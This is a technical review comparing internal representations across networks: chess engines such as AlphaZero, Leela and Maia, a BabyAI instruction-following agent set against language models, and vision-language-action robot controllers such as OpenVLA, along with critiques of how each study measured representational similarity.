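| 32,000 onwards | King safety, threats and mobility also helped to predict the value estimate |
| 64,000 | A probe halfway through the network predicted Stockfish's evaluation with an R² above 0.75 |
| 128,000 | The implied values of the pieces approached the conventional ones |

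Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion who co-wrote the paper, compared games from different stages of training before seeing these results. He also found that the network learned piece values first and improved at king safety later.

In a second training run, concept probes showed the concepts developing in much the same way, but networks from separate runs could still prefer different moves. In one well-known opening, two of four networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8%.

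Some concepts, including threats, were easiest to read in an early block and much harder in later ones. The network may discard this information after using it or convert it into a form that a linear probe cannot read. Comparing only the last layers of two networks could therefore miss much of what they have in common.

AlphaZero's training included no human games, so its human-like concepts are evidence of some convergence. But the probes can find only concepts the researchers specified. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. That analysis compares sets of games, so it does not show whether a network trained on human games would represent positions differently.

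### Look-ahead in Leela

McGrath and colleagues used a probe to detect, from AlphaZero's network, whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found stronger evidence in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They studied a transformer version of its network, which has a separate representation for each of the 64 squares. It learned from the recorded searches of an earlier network, so it imitates a system trained to win and did not learn from its own games.

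The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker one does not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its representation of h4 should already affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues replaced the representation of one square at a time with the same square's representation from a slightly altered position. Replacing the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, averaged only 0.55.

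They also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. A probe modelled on this head identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

This evidence comes from puzzles chosen to be hard to solve without calculation. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines, but that this depends strongly on the position. Look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and concludes that learned preferences override the look-ahead.

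A network might learn to look ahead without being trained to win. Strong human players think several moves ahead, so doing the same would help a network predict their moves. Applying Jenner and colleagues' tests to a network trained to predict human moves would show whether it looks ahead.

### Maia and the closest matched pairs

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes Maia, a chess network that uses AlphaZero's design but was trained on human games instead of self-play. Maia has nine versions, each for players of a different strength, and none uses search. According to *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024), Maia has the same architecture as Leela. That is true of Leela's older convolutional networks, but not of the transformer in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead.

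Maia and Leela choose different moves, particularly when the task is to predict weaker players. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, measured how often each network's preferred move matched the one a person had played. The best version of Maia was 11 percentage points more accurate than the best version of Leela for the weakest group of players, and 4.5 points more accurate for the strongest. Training to win and training to imitate therefore lead to more similar moves as the people being imitated get better, though networks can choose similar moves without having similar representations.

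Tang and colleagues also built Maia-2, a single network for all skill levels. It first processes the board, then combines the result with the two players' ratings. The researchers applied linear probes before and after this second stage, following the method used for AlphaZero. After the second stage, the probes recovered Stockfish's evaluation more accurately when the network was imitating stronger players. Their accuracy on simpler facts, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, did not vary with the skill level being imitated.

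Stockfish's evaluation was also harder to decode with probes after the second stage than before it. Tang and colleagues suggest that the network may be adjusting for human error. If so, it first evaluates the position better than the player would, then drops some of that information to predict the player's mistakes. Imitation would then reduce the information about the evaluation in the later layers without affecting the earlier ones. However, Maia-2 also learns to predict the game's result and the set of legal moves, so imitation alone may not explain the probe results.

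In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a more modern pair of networks, both the same kind of transformer. Leela-CF learned from games that Leela had played against itself, while Maia-3 learned from human games and predicted 57.1% of human moves in the main test. They found features in Maia-3 that respond to familiar tactics such as forks and pins, and traced these features to particular squares. They did not measure how similar the two networks' representations are.

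Adding the seven preceding positions to the input substantially improved the prediction of human moves, whereas AlphaZero gained only marginally from past positions. Earlier moves can reveal a player's plans and weaknesses, which help to predict the player's next move but do little to identify the best one. A network trained to imitate therefore gains more from representing how the game reached its current position than one trained to win.

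### Two meanings of a decodable board

The studies are hard to compare mainly because their networks receive different inputs and learn to produce different outputs.

| Network | Input | What it learns to output |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | List of moves | Next move in the record |
| Karvonen's chess model | Game as text | Next character |
| AlphaZero | Recent board positions | Search's move probabilities and the game's result |
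| Leela, as Jenner and colleagues studied it | Current board | An earlier network's search results |
| Maia-2 | Current board and both ratings | Human move, result, legal moves and details of the move |

AlphaZero receives the board position as input, while Othello-GPT receives only the moves. A probe that recovers the pieces therefore shows that Othello-GPT has computed the position, but only that AlphaZero has retained part of its input. If probes recover the board less accurately from Othello-GPT than from AlphaZero, the cause may be the difficulty of computing the position from moves rather than the predictive objective.

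A fairer test would use facts that neither network receives, such as whether a piece is under threat or what the best move will be two turns later. Another test could vary the input and keep the objective the same. Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), predicts human moves as Maia does, but from the history of moves instead of the board. Comparing the two could help show how much the input matters, although their architectures and sizes also differ.

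### The missing comparison

No one seems to have published a measurement of how similar a self-play network's representations are to those of a network trained to predict or imitate. Monroe and colleagues' architecture would be a good basis for this comparison. But Leela-CF and Maia-3 differ in size, training positions and inputs, so researchers would need to train new networks of equal size that receive only the current board.

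| Training positions | What the network learns to output |
|---|---|
| Self-play | Move probabilities from Leela's search |
| Human games | Move probabilities from Leela's search |
| Human games | The move the person played |
| Human games | The board after the next two moves |

The first two networks differ only in their training positions. The last three share their positions and differ in whether they learn winning moves, human moves or the future state of the board. Each kind should be trained several times from different random starting weights, and an untrained network would provide a further baseline. Because the first two networks learn from search results, the experiment would also need a network trained through self-play to test whether self-play adds anything.

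Researchers would then run all the networks on the same new positions, half from self-play and half from human games. They could compare the networks layer by layer, using nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA with a correction for chance. They could also probe for threats, king safety and future moves, and repeat Jenner and colleagues' replacement test to see which networks use look-ahead.

The human-move network might be impoverished, differing from the search-trained network only in that it lacks some of the future moves the latter represents. The two would instead be divergent if, for example, the search-trained network represented deeper tactics and the human-move network represented which mistakes are tempting.

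## An instruction-following agent compared with language models

In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Nicola Milano and Stefano Nolfi trained a simulated robot to follow written instructions such as "pick up the blue key". They compared its representations of 108 such instructions with those of six pretrained models, four trained on text and two on images with captions. They report strong agreement with four of the six, and conclude that language, vision and action converge on partly shared semantic structures. Nobody has yet compared chess networks trained to act with ones trained to predict.

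The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The 108 requests are worded so similarly that two models could agree about them without representing what they mean. The agent also learned from recordings, without reward or exploration.

### Carrying out requests in a grid world

The experiment uses BabyAI, a platform that Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built to study how agents learn to follow language. The agent moves around a flat grid containing coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors, and sees only the part nearby. It can turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop or open. Each run starts with the agent and objects in random positions.

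The original BabyAI language has more than 10¹⁹ possible instructions. Milano and Nolfi use a much smaller set, with six verb phrases for three tasks.

| Task | Verb phrases |
|---|---|
| Approach an object | "go to", "move towards" |
| Fetch an object | "pick up" |
| Keep away from an object | "escape from", "stay away", "avoid" |

Combining each phrase with three objects (box, key, ball) and six colours gives 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 instructions.

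A hand-written program that comes with the platform produced the 10,000 training demonstrations, about 93 per instruction. The original program had no routine for moving away from an object, so Milano and Nolfi presumably added one.

The agent's network has two branches. One turns the image into visual features, using two layers pretrained to classify photographs and two untrained ones. The other turns the instruction into 128 numbers, which the network uses to select relevant visual features. The network then outputs a probability for each of the six actions. Training raises the probability of the action the program took.

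Milano and Nolfi trained ten such networks from different random starting weights. The networks succeeded in up to 95% of keep-away tasks and 85% of the others, however the instruction was worded. More demonstrations would probably have helped, since Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues needed roughly 150,000 to 190,000 to reach 99% success on a similar single-room task.

The comparison with language models uses only the 128 numbers that represent the instruction. The network computes these before it combines the instruction with the image, so the results are about how the agent represents instructions, not the room.

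### Measuring the agreement

Three of the comparison models, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek, are "decoder-only" language models, which predict the next word. BERT learned mainly by filling in hidden words, while CLIP and BLIP learned from images paired with captions. DeepSeek may not be purely predictive, because the paper cites the report on R1, a version trained further with reinforcement learning.

The main measure is precision-at-*k*, which here means the nearest-neighbour overlap described at the start. The name comes from translation research, where the test is harder. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) measured how often a word's correct translation was among the *k* nearest of 200,000 candidates. Here, with 108 instructions and *k* = 15, two unrelated models would score 15/107, or 0.14, by chance.

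The second measure, Procrustes analysis, looks for the rotation or reflection *R* that brings the agent's representations *A* as close as possible to the other model's representations *B*:

$$D=\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\lVert RA-B\rVert^2$$

If the models have different numbers of dimensions, the researchers first reduce the larger space to its main directions of variation. *D* is 0 for a perfect match and, according to the paper, 1 for the random baseline.

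The table gives the average overlap between the ten agents and each model.

| Compared with | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.046 | 0.243 | 0.462 | 0.702 |
| LLaMA | 0.043 | 0.246 | 0.467 | 0.697 |
| Qwen | 0.052 | 0.248 | 0.467 | 0.679 |
| BLIP | 0.069 | 0.247 | 0.466 | 0.660 |
| BERT | 0.024 | 0.182 | 0.270 | 0.354 |
| CLIP | 0.009 | 0.052 | 0.227 | 0.306 |
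| Random vectors | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.131 |

The paper's text does not always match this table. For *k* = 15, the abstract gives a range of 0.70 to 0.73 for the decoder-only models and BLIP, whereas the table gives 0.66 to 0.70. The discussion gives 0.49 to 0.67 for the agent's overlap with the language and vision-language models.

The decoder-only models score between 0.83 and 0.93 with one another, at least 0.13 higher than the agent scores with them, though Milano and Nolfi describe the agent's agreement as only slightly lower. At *k* = 1, the agent and the four best-matching models agree on the nearest neighbour of only about 5 to 7 of the 108 instructions. CLIP's score at *k* = 1 is exactly what chance would give.

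The Procrustes results show weaker alignment. *D* was about 0.75 to 0.80 for the three decoder-only models, above 0.85 for BLIP and BERT, and close to 1 for CLIP. If 1 means no match, even the best rotation leaves at least three quarters of the variation unexplained. BLIP matches the agent well on neighbours but poorly after rotation, so whether it counts as strongly aligned depends on the measure.

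Milano and Nolfi also scored each rotation on the same 108 instructions they had fitted it to, which inflates the measured match. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023), Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues compared vision models with language models more strictly, fitting the rotation to 70% of the concepts and testing it on the rest.

### An agent that learned from recordings

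Milano and Nolfi contrast the passive learning of language models with learning through interaction, in which an agent shapes its own experience. But the training method they describe for their agent is ordinary behavioural cloning, although at one point they call it "reward-based imitation". The program chose every action in the training data.

In this respect the agent resembles the passive Atari networks described earlier. It also resembles a language model, since both learn to predict the next item in a record that someone else produced. The experiment can therefore show whether learning to predict actions leads to a representation of instructions similar to the one that comes from learning to predict words, but not what reward or exploration contributes.

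The pretrained vision layers are a smaller problem because they do not feed into the 128 numbers. They may still influence those numbers indirectly, since the network learns to represent instructions in a way that works with its visual features.

The design's main strength is that the branch that processes instructions started with no knowledge of language, so any agreement with LLaMA must have arisen in training or from the structure of the instructions. A robot controller built from a vision-language model could have inherited such agreement from that model.

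### How much shared wording could explain

Twelve instructions differ from "go to the red ball" in only one element (five in the verb phrase, two in the object and five in the colour). Another 45 differ in two elements, and 50 differ in all three.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows how this affects the scores. Suppose two models have no information about English and measure similarity only by the number of shared elements, all equally weighted. The same 12 instructions would be closest in both models, so they would share at least 12 of 15 neighbours, an overlap of 0.80. If each model filled its last three places at random from the next 45 instructions, the average overlap would be 0.81. If only *k* neighbours were compared, with *k* no greater than 12, each model would pick *k* of the same 12 instructions at random, and the expected overlap would be *k*/12.

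| *k* | Chance | Agent with decoder-only models and BLIP | Two models that only count shared elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04–0.07 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.81 |

The two imaginary models score higher with each other than the agent does with any real model, at every value of *k*. A score of 0.70 is therefore possible without any shared representation of what "go to" or "red" means.

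This does not prove that shared wording produced the scores, because real models may give some elements more weight than others. If two models both gave by far the most weight to the verb phrase, they would choose their 15 from the same 17 other instructions with that phrase, so they would agree on at least 13. If one gave the most weight to the verb phrase and the other to the colour, they could agree on at most two. Shared wording could therefore produce a high score like LLaMA's or a low one like CLIP's, depending on whether the two models weight the elements similarly.

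Language models respond strongly to shared words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared the internal activity of nine language models on pairs of sentences. Activity was more similar when the sentences shared a word with two different meanings, such as "bank", than when they used different words with the same meaning. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) likewise found that sentence similarity seems to depend mainly on word overlap across the types of model it tested, including LLaMA 2.

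Milano and Nolfi's method of extracting the representations may add to the effect. For the decoder-only models, they averaged the representations of all the words in an instruction, so the averages for two instructions that differ in one word cover mostly the same words.

For BERT, they instead used the representation of a special marker at the start of the sentence. Lin and Smith (2019), in *Situating Sentence Embedders with Nearest Neighbor Overlap*, found that this marker gives neighbours unlike those from most other methods, and that averaging BERT's word representations reduces the difference. BERT's low score may therefore be weak evidence about its training objective.

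### Why the paper's baselines do not settle it

Milano and Nolfi compare their scores with two baselines, random vectors and shuffled instructions. Random vectors carry no information about which instructions share words, so the model that counts shared elements would easily beat them. Scoring higher than random vectors is therefore not evidence of shared meaning.

For the second baseline, the researchers shuffled the pairing of instructions between two models 1,000 times and recalculated the overlap each time. After a shuffle, "go to the red ball" in one model might correspond to "avoid the grey key" in the other. Shuffling destroys agreement based on wording as well as agreement based on meaning. All the real models scored significantly higher than the shuffled versions, but two models that only count shared elements would also pass this test. The correction for chance that Gröger and colleagues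 recommend uses the same kind of shuffle, so it would not solve the problem.

The scores at *k* = 1 are more informative about meaning. If two models represented what a request asks for, "move towards the red ball" should be the nearest neighbour of "go to the red ball" in both. There are 36 approach instructions, each with one synonym, and 54 keep-away instructions, each with two. Two models that always ranked a synonym first would share a nearest neighbour for all 36 approach instructions and, if the order of the two synonyms were random in each model, for about half of the 54 keep-away instructions. That gives an overlap of at least 0.58, while the highest score in the paper is 0.07.

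So in each comparison, the nearest neighbour in at least one of the two models is usually not a synonym, but it is unclear which model. The agent acts equally well on synonymous requests, but it may treat them as equivalent only in its later layers.

The way the scores rise with *k* also suggests that the agreement is coarse. If two models agreed on a pool of 21 similar instructions but ranked them independently, the expected overlaps would be 0.05, 0.24, 0.48 and 0.71. These are close to the scores for all three decoder-only models. Koepke and colleagues similarly found that vision and language models share broad categories but differ in the detail within them.

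### The best case for shared meaning

Milano and Nolfi acknowledge that the instructions are simple and come from a closed vocabulary, and that the agent learned in a single simplified environment with a handful of actions. They also note that their measures compare geometry and do not test whether the models use their representations in the same way. They therefore interpret the result as evidence of shared organisation, not of identical grounding or understanding.

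This more modest reading has some support. CLIP and BERT received the same sentences as the other models but matched the agent much less well, so similar wording does not guarantee a high score. The result is also consistent across the ten agents, with standard deviations below 0.03 at *k* = 15. Even if the scores show only that the agent and the decoder-only models weight verbs, objects and colours similarly, that would be a limited form of convergence. It would be more interesting if the weights reflected what matters for the task than if they reflected, say, the fact that most of the verb phrases contain two words.

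An earlier experiment shows that an agent can organise words by kind without relying on shared wording. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) used rewards to train an agent in a simulated room with two objects. Each instruction was a single word, chosen from 56 words for shapes, colours, patterns, shades and directions. The agent gained 10 points for bumping into the right object and lost 10 for bumping into the wrong one.

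The agent's network came to group the words by class, although no two instructions had a word in common. This suggests, more strongly than the BabyAI comparison does, that learning to act can produce a meaningful organisation of words. However, each class calls for a different visual check, and the grouping may reflect only that. The researchers also did not compare the agent with a language model.

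*Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (2025) reports that two separately trained models, one that recognises actions and one that performs them, become more alike early in training. *Sensorimotor Alignment* finds that robot models tend to succeed more often when examples with similar image and text features also have similar recorded arm movements. This correlation is weak for robot models adapted from vision-language models when the comparison uses only text features.

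### Separating meaning from wording

The simplest control is a model that only records which words are present. It would represent each instruction by 15 numbers, one for each verb phrase, object and colour, with adjustable weights for the three categories. If this model matched LLaMA as well as the agent does, the comparison would not be evidence that learning to act had produced the agreement.

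Researchers could also remove the effect of wording before comparing the models. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, do this for inputs in general. If *K* is a model's table of similarities between items and $K_0$ is the table of similarities between the raw inputs, they replace *K* with

$$K' = K-\hat\alpha K_0$$

where regression gives the value of $\hat\alpha$ that removes as much of the input similarity as possible. In one example, two image networks with randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between two related trained networks. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 and 0.72. For the BabyAI instructions, $K_0$ would record shared elements, preferably with a separate term for each kind.

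A more selective shuffle would keep the pattern of shared words and break only the match between their meanings. For example, researchers could swap "red" and "blue" throughout one model's list of instructions, and rearrange the verb phrases and objects just as consistently. Any two instructions would still share as many elements as before, but "go to" in one model might now correspond to "avoid" in the other. There are 6! × 3! × 6! = 3,110,400 such rearrangements. If the true pairing scored no higher than most of them, the comparison would give no evidence that the models represent the meaning of any particular word similarly.

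Synonyms allow a more direct test. "Avoid the red ball" differs by one element from both "escape from the red ball" and "go to the red ball", so the number of shared elements is the same for both pairs. A model that represents the meaning should place "avoid the red ball" closer to "escape from the red ball". Researchers could test this for all 18 combinations of object and colour, first in the agent and then in each language model.

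They could also give the language models reworded instructions while the agent keeps the originals. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) does something similar for questionnaires, averaging the representations of 30 rewordings of each item and banning the questionnaire's stock phrases. If the agreement remained after such rewording, it would be much harder to attribute to shared words.

An untrained copy of the agent is also necessary, because networks can resemble one another before they learn anything. In a baseline test in *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026), language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models.

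To find out what reward adds, which none of these controls would show, researchers would have to train the same network by reward in the same rooms, and train another copy to predict the next image from the instruction and the action. This is feasible, since Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues found that an agent trained with PPO needs about a million episodes to reach 99% success at going to a named object in a single room. Researchers could then compare the copies with one another and with LLaMA, using instructions that differ in meaning but not in how many words they share.

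## Vision-language models trained to control robots

Milano and Nolfi compared their agent with language models that played no part in its training. Many robot controllers, by contrast, begin as predictive models. A vision-language-action model starts out as a vision-language model, so researchers can compare the same network before and after robot training, and any difference must come from that training.

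### From words to arm movements

A vision-language model has an image encoder that turns a picture into a series of representations, one for each small patch. A transformer processes these together with the words of a question and outputs an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

To move a robot arm, the network usually outputs seven numbers at each step: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, fits these numbers into its existing vocabulary. It divides the range of each number into bins and assigns the bins to rarely used word tokens, which lose their original meaning, as *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) explains. For example, if an arm can move up to 5 centimetres either way in one step, each of 256 bins covers about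 0.4 millimetres. Other models, such as π0, have a separate action head, a smaller network that outputs continuous values.

The usual training method is behavioural cloning, from demonstrations that pair camera images and an instruction with the recorded actions. For OpenVLA, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{action}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \text{image},\ \text{instruction},\ y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

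where $y_t$ is the *t*-th action token. A language model's loss has the same form, so OpenVLA still learns by predicting the next token. But only action tokens now count, and the loss does not penalise the network for forgetting what a traffic sign means.

### OpenVLA before and after

In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model it started from. Their VL-Think test checks knowledge through a simple task in which a simulated arm picks up a carrot, which is always easy to grasp, and places it on the board that matches the instruction, such as the one showing a yield sign. Prismatic cannot control an arm, so the researchers showed it the first image and asked whether the matching board was there and, if so, where.

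| Concept on the board | Prismatic, answering in words | OpenVLA, acting |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Odd or even number | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Laundry symbol | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Shape | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Traffic sign | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Direction of an arrow | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Weather symbol | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Public information sign | 0.62 | 0.24 |

The researchers suggest that the model retains its knowledge of colour because colour is useful for control and appears in the robot data. A network cannot reliably copy a demonstration of "put the red block in the bowl" without distinguishing red from other colours, so training on the action loss helps preserve that knowledge. Weather symbols have no effect on any recorded action, so the action loss does not help preserve knowledge of them.

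OpenVLA had to respond by moving the arm instead of answering, which could account for some of the drop. Colour scores did not fall, which suggests that having to act does not lower every score by the same amount. However, the demonstrations may have given OpenVLA practice in acting on colour words specifically. It might still recognise a weather symbol but be unable to use it to guide the arm.

Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues showed Prismatic and OpenVLA photographs of cups, bottles and knives, asked whether they saw the object, and plotted each model's representation of the object's name in two dimensions. The three kinds of object formed separate clusters in Prismatic but overlapped heavily in OpenVLA. This comparison is only visual, and such plots distort distances. The question also contains the object's name, so the overlap could reflect a change in how the network represents words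 as much as a change in how it represents pictures.

The researchers also mapped which parts of an image the networks attend to. OpenVLA's attention was diffuse and often fell on the background, while the attention of Qwen2.5-VL, another vision-language model, focused on the relevant object. Because Qwen2.5-VL is not OpenVLA's base model, the difference may have existed before any robot training.

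When OpenVLA was trained on another 1,400 demonstrations, the accuracy of a linear probe that sorts photographs into 100 categories fell only slightly, from 79.9% to 77.5%. The original training that turned Prismatic into OpenVLA may have done more damage, but this comparison does not measure it. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) likewise reports little forgetting in models that already control robots.

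### Missing knowledge or missing answers

Tests that require an answer in words can exaggerate the loss. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on robot data alone cut its score on the POPE test from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in a picture, so random answers would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers, and it is little evidence of whether the model still represented the objects.

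Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, had seven robot models answer 1,720 questions by using a simulated arm to place a cube on one of two pictures. In this test, called Act2Answer, OpenVLA chose the right colour 89% of the time and the right shape 64% of the time, but scored between 45% and 52% in the other ten categories, which included emotions, traffic signs and celebrities. Prismatic, which answered in words, scored between 52% and 99% in those ten categories.

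The researchers then trained linear probes on each layer to identify the correct picture, using categories such as emotion and counting, in which most of the robot models had acted at chance. In OpenVLA, accuracy was 68.7% at the best layer of the language model and 64.6% at the best layer of the part that produces actions. In π0, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 55.4%. Some of the knowledge was therefore present in the middle of the network, but there was less of it near the output, and it did not determine what the arm did.

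PaliGemma, the vision-language model π0 is based on, scored close to 50% in every category when it answered in words. Since π0 chose the right colour 86% of the time, PaliGemma probably failed because of the format of the questions. These scores therefore can't show how much π0 lost in robot training.

A common remedy for the loss is to mix ordinary image questions into the robot training. Models trained this way generally did better on Act2Answer, and one of them, Magma, recognised celebrities 94% of the time. But these models also differ from OpenVLA in other ways, so the mixing may not explain their better results. In *TwinBrainVLA*, an equal mix of the two kinds of data did not prevent the loss.

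### Anchoring a controller to its original model

In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model on demonstrations of simulated tabletop tasks. During training, they tracked its accuracy on GQA, a test with questions about the objects in a picture, their attributes and their positions. Standard behavioural cloning cut that accuracy by 94% within 10,000 steps. They also tested a way to prevent this loss.

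Their remedy, anchoring, uses a frozen copy of the original model, which receives the same images and instructions as the model in training. An extra loss penalises differences between the two:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{anchor}}=\frac{1}{LNd}\sum_{u=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(H_u[i,j]-H^{\text{frozen}}_u[i,j]\right)^2$$

Here $H_u[i,j]$ is the *j*-th of the *d* numbers that represent token *i* in layer *u*, with *L* layers and *N* image and word tokens. The network can still change, but training penalizes this, so it should change mainly where doing so improves its actions.

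The full method also trains the network to name the main direction of each recorded movement, such as "left" or "up". With both additions, the model kept about 65% of its original accuracy on GQA.

The researchers tested the controllers on the original tasks and on versions with reworded instructions, replaced objects or swapped positions. The table gives success rates in per cent. The first column shows the range across four sets of tasks, and the last shows the average across the three kinds of change.

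| Training | Original tasks | Reworded | Objects replaced | Positions swapped | Average with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model frozen, only the action head trained | 84.5–89.6 | 56.0 | 73.4 | 0.0 | 43.1 |
| Standard cloning | 89.0–99.8 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 2.3 | 61.0 |
| Anchoring and direction words | 90.8–99.8 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 22.6 | 71.9 |

Anchoring alone averaged 68.1% on the changed tasks, so it can account for most of the improvement. The direction words help only if they are correct. When Dalal and colleagues kept the anchoring but consistently used the wrong words, such as "right" for every forward movement, the average fell to 61.4%.

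Anchoring also kept the model's representations closer to the originals. In the last layer, the similarity (CKA) between the new and original representations of the instruction's words was 0.34 after standard cloning and 0.91 after the full method. The damage was greater in layers closer to the output, which fits the view that part of what the model loses is the ability to express its knowledge.

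An experiment with a real arm shows that a trained model can also ignore colour words. Dalal and colleagues trained a larger model to pick up a green mug, then told it to pick up a pink one. After standard cloning, it still took the green mug in 90% of trials. The model trained with the full method always picked up the pink mug, but placed it on the plate in only 40% of trials. The standard model could ignore the word "green" because it never needed the word to tell mugs apart during training.

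### What the frozen model lacked

The frozen model kept all its knowledge but did worse at control than the model that had lost 94% of its accuracy on picture questions. The predictive representation was therefore not enough for good control either, at least with this action head. The frozen model succeeded in most attempts at the original tasks, but the action head seems to have learned to rely on features that changed with the wording or layout.

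Dalal and colleagues trained a linear probe to read from the model's last layer which of six directions the next movement would take. They fitted the probe on one set of tasks and also tested it on another set with different objects.

| Model | Same set of tasks | Different objects |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 43.8% | 22.8% |
| Standard cloning | 86.0% | 21.4% |
| Anchoring alone | 70.7% | 28.5% |
| Anchoring and direction words | 94.4% | 30.3% |

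Standard behavior cloning made the robot's next movement much easier to decode from the model's internal representations, but only in familiar scenes. Training also removed the model's ability to answer questions about pictures. The trained controller is therefore better described as having diverged from the original model than as a poorer version of it, though much of what it gained was specific to its training tasks.

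In another test, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues froze only OpenVLA's image encoder and trained the rest on new demonstrations. The model then succeeded at most 5% of the time under changed conditions. They conclude that the fixed visual features no longer matched the rest of the network as it trained. But Dalal and colleagues froze the language model as well and still got a working controller, so the failure probably has more to do with OpenVLA or its training setup than with predictive features in general.

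### Choosing a teacher

Anchoring is one of a family of alignment losses, which pull a network in training (the student) towards a frozen one (the teacher). The teacher need not be the student's earlier self. Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, inspired by the Platonic representation hypothesis, used a separate vision model called C-RADIOv3. Their total loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{action}}-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\bigl(P(h_j),z_j\bigr)$$

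where $h_j$ is the student's representation of image patch *j* in a middle layer and $z_j$ is the teacher's. The projector *P* converts the student's 4,096 numbers per patch to the teacher's 768, and λ sets the strength of the pull. After training, the teacher and projector are no longer needed.

The projector worked better with fixed random weights than with trained ones. A trainable projector can learn to imitate the teacher by itself, which lowers the loss without improving the student.

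With this loss, OpenVLA's success rate with unfamiliar objects rose from 49% to 61%. Its VL-Think score rose from 0.69 to 0.82 for colour and from 0.40 to 0.48 for shape, but changed little for most of the symbols and signs. A vision teacher may improve how a network represents the appearance of a laundry symbol, for example, without restoring the link between the symbol and its meaning.

*Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 ready-made vision encoders as teachers for π0.5, a stronger successor to π0. None of them raised π0.5's success rate by more than one percentage point in familiar surroundings, and all of them lowered it by 10 to 39 points with new textures, lighting and distracting objects. If strong models all converged on one representation useful for everything, any good vision model should have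 been a useful teacher.

The researchers explain this by how well a network groups situations that call for the same action. For each moment in a demonstration, they find the ten nearest neighbours in the network's representation and compare the expert's next 50 actions at each. Averaged over moments and tasks, the score is

$$\text{BSM}=1-\frac{\text{average difference in actions from the nearest neighbours}}{\text{average difference in actions from random moments}}$$

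For example, if the actions differ by 2 units between neighbours and 5 units between random moments of the same task, the score is 0.6. A score of 0 means that the actions of neighbours in the representation are no more alike than those of random moments of the task.

The original π0.5 scored higher than all 11 vision encoders, so each encoder pulled it towards a representation less suited to action. An encoder could still help a model that scored lower than the encoder did. DINOv2, which scored 0.509, raised the average success rate of a version of OpenVLA, which scored 0.314, from 17.5% to 25.8%. It lowered the success rate of π0, which scored 0.522, from 46.6% to 41.9%.

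Across 14 teachers, the score correlated strongly with the student's success in changed surroundings (0.87). Three of the teachers were special cases, including an untrained network and a version of π0.5 that had been trained in the changed surroundings. The student's highest and lowest success rates both came with these three teachers, which may have inflated the correlation. The reversal with DINOv2 is more convincing, because the teacher stayed the same and only the student changed.

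These results suggest that robot training and visual prediction produce different representations rather than a single shared one. Networks trained to control robots can group situations by the action they require better than predictive vision models do, much as PPO grouped states by action in the labyrinth. A network can therefore become better suited to control as its representations become less like those of a vision model.

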